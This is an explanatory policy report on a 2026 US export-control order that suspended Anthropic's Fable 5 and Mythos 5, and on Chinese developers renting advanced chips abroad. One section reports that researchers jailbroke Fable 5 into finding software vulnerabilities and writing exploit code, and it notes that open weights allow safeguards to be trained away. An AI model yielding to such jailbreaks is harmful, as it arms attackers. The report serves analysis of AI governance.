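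At 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to bar every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

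Americans lost access to the models because the order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as people abroad. An IP address doesn't show a user's nationality, so Anthropic couldn't use it to block only the foreigners there. If the order had covered only people abroad, Anthropic could have blocked foreign IP addresses and kept serving the United States, though some users would have evaded the block.

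On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed partners abroad.

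### The security dispute

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

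David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Another official told Axios' *Scoop* that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

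Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. Anthropic said that if a finding like this justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one.

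Kimi K2.7 is the most awkward example for the government because anyone can download its weights, so a foreign attacker could have got the same help from a model that American officials cannot withdraw. But officials may have worried less about those vulnerabilities than about what else a jailbreak might unlock, since Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Almost all the public evidence on how serious the jailbreak in this case was comes from the company.

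Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and significant compute for testing and research.

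An executive order of 2 June had made such testing voluntary and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence ten days later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate (S&P Global, 2026). The government's power to stop a service therefore also helps it set conditions for later releases.

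### When answering a foreigner counts as an export

Lutnick's letter required a separate licence for each export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). An export normally leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within the same foreign country. American controls can therefore apply to a product after it has left the United States. The wording about destinations might have covered even an American using Fable 5 in Paris.

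The reference to foreign persons comes from the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. The rule makes sense for blueprints, because an engineer who has studied them can take the knowledge home, but Lutnick applied the same idea to people who use a chatbot.

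He used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

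Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against supplying foreign military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second plausibly justifies keeping Mythos 5 from those services, but it is a weak justification for a ban that also covered a Canadian law clerk.

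Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

| What the government controls | Whom this affects | How well it fits the law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives a copy, and foreign staff who work with them directly | Best, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Users who receive those answers | Arguable, if the answers contain information needed to develop or use controlled items |
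| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Worst, because using software over a network has not traditionally counted as an export |

The order's worldwide effect depended on export controls covering remote use of the models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use of controlled items, including advanced chips. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this authority.

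Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how Commerce could answer. Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. Enough use might then transfer much of the technology, even though the weights never move. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If object code is not a deemed export despite that possibility, it is hard to see why a few prompts from a student in Boston should be.

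This seems right for ordinary users but less clear for a laboratory sending millions of prompts. Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive because officials who fear a dangerous release can stop it first and settle the technical argument afterwards.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans questioned the process, asking Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. His answer addresses the use of such a letter, but Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology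 section, which has its own procedure.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the suit may become moot, as the Microsoft email case did. But American courts sometimes continue with such a case if the government could easily repeat its action, and Legion can point out that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the controls.

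### Customers served from Stockholm

Many businesses use Claude through a cloud company. According to AWS, Fable 5 had launched in Northern Virginia and Stockholm on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models. A European customer could therefore get answers from a machine in Sweden. AWS's *Regional availability by models* explains that, for customers with data-residency rules, Bedrock can keep requests to some models within one region or within the EU.

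The cut-off also applied in Stockholm. At 01:26 UTC on 13 June, about four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the notice.

A request to a model on a cloud service goes through roughly these steps:

1. The customer's software sends a prompt and a credential to the cloud region.
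2. The control plane checks whether that account may use that model.
3. If it may, the prompt goes to machines that hold the weights.
4. The machines calculate an answer and send it back.

The cloud company can withdraw a model just by changing the answer at the second step, without anyone entering the data centre or removing the weights.

Other clouds divide the work differently. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic runs its own models on Microsoft's Foundry service, whichever hosting option the customer chooses, while Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure. A German company may find it easier to approve a model that Microsoft runs, but this would give little protection against an order like Lutnick's, because Microsoft is American too. Anyone who knowingly helps with an illegal export can also be punished, so AWS would have taken a serious legal risk if it had ignored Anthropic's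 request and kept serving Europeans from Stockholm.

The Swedish government did not order the shutdown and had no obvious way to reverse it. Its police could have seized the machines, but they would probably have needed encryption keys and Anthropic's software to restart the service. A European company operating the data centre could at least have kept the model running during a legal dispute, if it already had usable weights. But American re-export rules would still have applied to its copy, and the company could have lost business in the United States by defying them.

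Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also advised companies to check coding tools and sales software that might call the models automatically. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, the earlier version that Anthropic had unveiled in April. The security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they still had access to it. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that international companies applied strict geographical rules to Anthropic's models, and that the American bank JPMorgan Chase cut off access for its staff in Hong Kong.

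#### ENISA's long wait

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted to use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic proposed giving it access in late May, after the EU lobbied for it. Press accounts differ on whether ENISA had begun using the model by 12 June or had only been promised access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and the EU lost it days later.

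A foreign agency can be left without the latest model even when no export order is in force. After the controls ended, ENISA still had to wait until September to begin testing Mythos 5, and it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Lutnick's order accounts for only part of that delay because it lasted 18 days. Anthropic and the EU had also spent months negotiating the terms. The UK's AI Security Institute was among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, but it did not receive version 5.1 before its release (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

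### How other governments responded

In a restrained first response two days after the order, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then raised the matter with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) observes that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than the company that made it.

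Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and that American officials indicated any relaxation would probably apply to everyone. Britain did not get different treatment, even though it had close intelligence ties with the US and its AI institute had already tested Anthropic's models.

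At the G7 summit in France that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. French politicians called for faster support for Mistral, the Paris AI company. The Commission's July action plan included structured access to advanced AI for security work (German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*), and the Commission is preparing a secure testing platform with ENISA for the end of 2026. Europeans could examine models on the platform, but a developer would still have to supply them, perhaps with the US government's permission. The sovereign-cloud law that the Commission had proposed nine days before the order has a similar limit, because its rules on foreign control may not cover a model's weights.

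A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the description of the order as a kill switch aimed at Europe. It argues that Americans lost the models too, and that officials may have chosen export law because it was the only tool available. That is a fair reading of the events of 12 June, but it fits those of 26 June less well. By then the government could choose who got Mythos 5 back, and every organisation it approved was American. Urgency may partly explain this, since the list included operators of American critical infrastructure, but a hospital in Lyon would have been without the model whatever the motive.

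### Copies that stay with the user

A user who has downloaded a model's weights does not have to pass the check that cut off Fable 5. If the US government had ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K2.7, Moonshot could have closed its website and paid service, but copies already downloaded in Lyon or Toronto would have kept working.

This protection comes from having the file and being able to run it. Someone who uses an open-weight model through an American cloud can lose access just as Fable's customers did, although another host can offer the same model. Running a large one privately takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need

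**1,560 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 19.5 chips**

or 20 in practice, before allowing any memory for users' prompts. A ministry or a large bank can buy that many, but a small law firm probably can't justify the cost.

The user of an open-weight model also gives up some quality. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month lag may hardly matter for summarising case files. Anthropic's customers had to accept a similar loss of quality in June, when they fell back on Opus 4.8.

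Replacing a closed model with an open one is harder in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in this area, roughly where closed models had been in March or April. That lag would matter to an agency trying to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, so a downloaded model would have been a poor substitute for Mythos 5 in June.

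Moonshot could also stop publishing its weights, or the Chinese government could restrict their export. A European government that had downloaded each release would keep those models, but they would slowly fall behind as other models improved.

The same permanence is a problem for safety. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could add a classifier and apply it to every user at once. Moonshot cannot do this for copies of Kimi on other people's machines, and anyone who has the weights can remove many of the safeguards with further training. If a downloadable model turns out to be seriously dangerous, no government can recall it from everybody who has it. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models already had the capability that worried him. If they did, his order mainly inconvenienced lawful users of Anthropic's model, since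 an attacker could download an open-weight model instead.

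## Chinese developers training on rented chips outside China

The Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 over a network as an export, but it had long held that using a chip remotely was not one. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally receive an advanced Nvidia chip in Shanghai could generally rent the same chip in Malaysia and use it remotely.

### Why renting was generally legal

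The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips, so whether renting them out was legal depended on whether selling time on a chip counted as any of these. BIS (2009) had already answered that question in an advisory opinion for a company that asked about cloud computing. It reasoned that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service was outside the export rules and the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

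Under the opinion, the provider would also not normally count as the exporter if a foreign customer took the results of its calculations out of the United States. The question had been about stored data and ordinary programs, but a trained model's weights are also the result of a calculation. BIS held this position until November 2026, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

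The rules for shipping chips were much stricter. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026, after dropping a different set of chip rules had left some doubt, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls, but trade lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said the guidance changed little.

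| What the Chinese company did | Where the chips were | US licence needed before November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Bought them | China | Yes |
| Bought them through its own subsidiary | Malaysia | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Rented them from a Malaysian operator | Malaysia | Generally no |

The last row had exceptions. Americans could not knowingly provide computing services that directly assisted certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. In May 2025 BIS added that a supplier might need a licence to ship chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knew the operator would train a Chinese company's model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" in these rules includes being aware that something is highly probable.

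BIS also warned that it might put foreign operators who supported such training, even if they had broken no rule, on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American goods (Arnold & Porter, *Rescind and Replace*, 2025). Training an ordinary commercial chatbot was still allowed.

The word "generally" matters because BIS may now disagree about some past rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips includes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

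### Sixty hard drives in Malaysia

Huang and Lin (2025) give the most detailed account of a rental in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal article. They reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, which the reporters did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data there to train a model, and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

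A server of this kind usually has eight AI chips, so the company probably had about 2,400. That is 2.4% of the roughly 100,000 that Grok 4's training is estimated to have required, but it was enough to train a serious model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months.

The original report gives 80 terabytes as the total for all 60 drives, or about 1.3 terabytes per drive, which is an ordinary size. Many retellings give a much larger total. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, for example, says that each drive held 80 terabytes, for a total of 4.8 petabytes (4,800 terabytes), but the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes.

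The mistake affects how one explains the flight. Eighty terabytes is 640 trillion bits, and dividing by the speed of the link gives these times:

| Link speed | 80 terabytes | 4.8 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 74 days | 12 years |
| 1 gigabit per second | 7.4 days | 444 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | 18 hours | 44 days |

If the data came to 80 terabytes, the company could have sent it all overnight over a fast enough link, but if it came to 4.8 petabytes, flying it would have been almost the only option.

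The engineers reportedly flew because they thought an internet transfer could take months. That implies a speed of around 100 megabits per second, which is slow for a company that can rent 300 servers. Such a speed is still plausible, because connections out of China are often congested and a dedicated international line is expensive.

Tom's Hardware gives another reason, that a long online transfer might have attracted attention. Huang and Lin say the engineers wanted to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, but they don't say the engineers were worried about someone watching the network. That motive is possible, but there is less evidence for it.

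The results could have gone home over the network instead of in a suitcase. If they came to 500 gigabytes, even the slow link would have carried them in about 11 hours.

The company had used the same data centre since July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors checked more strictly who was using the chips, the data centre's operator asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. Both companies thought this might attract less scrutiny. A corporate registry document supports the account of the new entity, but much of the rest comes from people involved in the plans. The companies' caution doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, and Huang and Lin note that the layers of intermediaries between Nvidia and the eventual users of its chips make it hard to judge whether anyone did.

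### Indonesia and Singapore

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on a cluster in Jakarta with about the same number of chips, but from Nvidia's much newer Blackwell generation. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 2,304 chips, in 32 racks of 72, for about $100 million. INF Tech, an AI company from Shanghai, was to use them. The seller was Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese group on the Entity List. INF Tech said that it did no military research and complied with American export rules.

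INF Tech could not have bought those racks without a licence, even for an office in Jakarta, but the arrangement as reported was probably legal because Indosat owned them.

The allegations about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, are more serious. The company split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and Megaspeed said it followed the rules.

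Megaspeed is suspected of sending restricted chips into China, which required a licence, and of keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese customers, which generally did not. Selling remote access in this way was legal for most of Megaspeed's existence. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, a report published when the new rule came out, says the company is "suspected" of it, which may make it sound like a crime.

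### What is known about Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking export controls. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his claim that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

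Kratsios made two accusations with different legal consequences. Acquiring the servers without a licence would have broken American rules, but using somebody else's chips in Thailand probably would not have, unless the operator had obtained them illegally or the model was for a prohibited use. Kratsios also used the word "likely", so his statement doesn't establish what Moonshot did in Thailand.

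Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on that report. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House, according to Stan (2026) in *White House*. Ferreira (2026) writes in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that Moonshot had reportedly got around both Chinese import controls and American export controls.

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out. That could have been enough time to distill Fable late in K3's training, but not enough for distillation to account for most of what K3 can do.

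In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents that appear to show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far too few to train a leading model. If the documents are genuine, renting would not have made the arrangement legal, because the chips should not have reached China without a licence.

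Moonshot was also reportedly enquiring about Nvidia chips in Europe that month, though it had not signed any deals. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, describes approaches to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). Moonshot mainly wanted to run its models there but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

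Public evidence shows that K3 exists and roughly how capable it is, but not where Moonshot trained it. The company could plausibly have used Blackwell chips outside China, legal or smuggled chips inside China, or both.

### How much compute Chinese developers use abroad

Public figures come from individual deals and spending plans, so any total is a rough guess. The US government did not have complete information either. In late July 2026, a few days after Kratsios made his accusations, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

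The clusters in Malaysia and Indonesia together have fewer than 5,000 chips. Huang and Lin mention another Beijing company that took over a lease on 200 servers in Malaysia, which would add about 1,600 chips. The largest Chinese companies probably use far more. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion on AI computing abroad that year, compared with about $5.5 billion on chips in China. In November 2025 it reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres.

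The reported price in Indonesia gives a way to convert money into chips:

**$100 million ÷ 2,304 chips ≈ $43,000 per chip**

At that price, Megaspeed's reported $2 billion of purchases would buy about 46,000 chips, and ByteDance's $6.8 billion about 157,000. Both figures are probably too high as estimates of Chinese use. Megaspeed may have had other customers. ByteDance would have had to spend part of its budget on buildings, electricity and rent, and it needs some of its foreign chips for TikTok. The two totals may also overlap if ByteDance rented chips from companies like Megaspeed.

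The best estimate is therefore that Chinese developers rent tens of thousands of advanced chips outside China, and possibly more than 100,000. The low end would be enough to run several projects like the Malaysian one at once. The high end would be comparable to the cluster used to train Grok 4, but only if one developer could use all the chips together, and the known rentals are spread across operators and countries.

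### What the controls still did

The controls made training slower and more awkward. The company in the Malaysian case spent more than eight weeks preparing its data and adjusting its program in China, because major changes would be difficult once the data had left. Researchers normally find problems partway through a project and go back to change the data, but a team will do this less often if it has to fly in a new batch.

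They probably added less to the cost. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a fairly typical price for an Nvidia H100 in 2025, renting 2,400 chips cost about $4.3 million a month. Renting can be cheaper than buying for a company that needs the chips for only a few months.

The controls also left Chinese developers dependent on foreign companies. The Malaysian data centre could ask its customer to rent through a different company, and could presumably have ended the lease. Its staff had physical access to the machines holding the customer's data and partly trained model weights. Nvidia could also ask questions, because the data centre would want to buy more chips from it.

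Finally, renters were exposed to changes in American policy. The Biden administration proposed caps on chip sales to countries such as Malaysia in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped them in May. An investor who put $5 million into a fund that leases Nvidia servers told Huang and Lin that the fund's managers had urged speed "before the rules tighten up". BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) did tighten the rules, giving data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

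It is much harder to say how far all this held back Chinese models. By December 2026, the best were only about three months behind the best public American models. But Chinese developers also had domestic chips, stockpiles and smuggled hardware. From January 2026, BIS also considered applications to export some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Rental was therefore most valuable for Blackwell chips, which still could not be legally exported to China.

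### What the host countries wanted

Malaysia had little reason to stop renting chips to Chinese developers, because Chinese customers helped to pay for the growth of its data centres. It imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia together had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity, about as much as London and Frankfurt combined.

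After the hard-drive story, the Malaysian trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions". But it also said that circumventing export controls was illegal, and it offered to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

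In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. The rule addressed smuggling, Washington's main complaint at the time. It did not restrict rental, because a Chinese company that trains a model in Johor and takes the weights home exports no chips.

In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying about where Nvidia servers would end up. Its government said it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls but would not let businesses use their links with Singapore to avoid them.

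These governments could physically inspect the data centres and disconnect Chinese customers, but they saw no breach of their own law in ordinary rental, and stopping it would have driven away investment. The United States could not inspect a building in Malaysia on its own authority, but it could restrict the supply of new chips, a threat that matters to a country trying to build more data centres. Stanciuc reports that the US Commerce Department drafted rules to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand and then shelved them. The Chinese government said it opposed "any act of coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China".

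### Chinese limits on taking data abroad

China also regulates the data that Chinese companies take to these machines. Under rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data", which covers information relevant to national security or the economy. It also needs one to export the personal data of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal data about more than 10,000. Data count as exported if they are sent over a network, carried abroad on a hard drive, or read by someone abroad while stored on a server in China. The Irish regulator's view of remote access in TikTok's case is similar.

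Text and pictures from the public web are easier to take out of China than hospital records or a bank's customer files. The Financial Times reported that Chinese companies therefore had to customise models in China for local clients, even if they had trained the original model abroad. Huang and Lin do not say what the spreadsheets and videos in the suitcases contained, or whether the company had sought approval to export them.

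### The argument over allowing rental

People who would allow rental usually compare it with selling chips to China. A buyer in Shanghai can use a chip for years, and the United States has no practical way to take it back. A rented chip in Jakarta still belongs to an Indonesian company, which can refuse to renew the lease. Because that company wants more American hardware, the US government can pressure it if relations with China worsen, and the Chinese developer loses access within days.

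Nvidia told Huang and Lin that American security benefits when the world's cloud services run on American infrastructure rather than foreign competitors' products. A ban might also push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips sooner, and their orders would help Huawei improve those chips.

Opponents reply that a developer rents chips to obtain a model, which it then takes out of the country where the chips are. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, described such rental as one of the "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS says it is concerned that models trained on this hardware could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

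K3 illustrates the problem, if Moonshot did train it partly in Thailand. BIS began its review of offshore rental only after Moonshot had released the model. BIS could still have pressed the Thai operator to end the lease, but that would not have removed any copies of the weights. A training run may take only two months, so a government that learns about it from the finished model is too late to stop it.

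The supporters' best answer is that developers need to keep renting compute. Moonshot needs it to train its next model and to serve users of its current one, which is apparently why it approached European operators. Each new lease gives the United States another chance to refuse or set terms. These repeated chances are more useful against a company that wants to stay near the frontier than against one that needs only a single dangerous model.

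Chip rentals seem to give the United States more power than chip sales, if it can identify the customers and is willing to cut them off. Before November 2026, it was poorly placed to do either. BIS's authority over cloud services was still in doubt, and BIS had told operators that they did not need to ask about customers' nationality, so they had little reason to find out who ultimately owned those customers.

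## The US rule on remote use of advanced chips

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that gives data centre operators abroad a reason to find out who owns their customers. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies, and the operator may need one to rent out chips it already has. The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", which means that BIS may still amend it after reading public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

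### Which chips, customers and countries

The rule covers AI chips for data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell models, and the servers that contain them. It creates two licence requirements, one based on the data centre's customers and the other on the country it is in.

The customer requirement applies worldwide. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" volume of compute to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The requirement also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. BIS decides applications case by case, so it could approve a rental on conditions.

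A volume is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. TPP is the measure that BIS uses to rate chips:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value**

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The limit is therefore about 758 H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000, so the limit is about 300 GB200s, or slightly more than four racks of 72.

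The rentals that prompted the rule were well above this limit. The roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta come to nearly eight times the limit, and the 300 servers in Malaysia, if they held H100s, come to about three times. The limit still allows large training runs. A customer at the limit, with 757 H100s, could repeat DeepSeek's two-month V3 run in a little over five months. But V3 is two years old, and training a leading model now takes far more compute.

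The country requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips there even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must then file reports. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

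The two requirements work independently:

| Data centre | Chinese-owned customers below the limit | Chinese-owned customers above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator in Johor | Licence needed, because of the country | Licence needed, because of the country and the customers |
| American operator in Johor | No licence, but the supplier must report | Licence needed, because of the customers |
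| Japanese operator in Osaka | No licence | Licence needed, because of the customers |

The customer requirement exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or videos for users. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to run TikTok's feed.

BIS repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced, in the same document. That rule would have required licences to export chips to almost every country and to export the weights of some advanced models. The repeal removes weights from the control list. The new rule therefore covers the machines a Chinese company uses to train a model abroad, but not transferring the trained model to China.

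### An example in Johor

Suppose a Chinese AI company has a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary rents 1,024 H100s from a Malaysian operator in Johor. The cluster has a TPP of 16.2 million, which is above the limit. Registering the subsidiary in Singapore doesn't help, because its ultimate parent is in China. Who needs a licence depends on the timing:

- If the operator still has to buy the chips, the supplier needs a licence to send them to Malaysia. If the supplier knows about the tenant, BIS will also consider the application under the customer requirement.
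- If the operator already has the chips and signs the lease now, the operator needs a licence, although nothing leaves the building. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia. If another company owns the chips, the duty may fall on the owner.
- If the lease began before 19 November, the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence for continuing it.

The Singapore subsidiary does not have to apply for anything, though it could be liable if it knowingly helped the operator break the rules. The Malaysian government has no part in the licensing decision.

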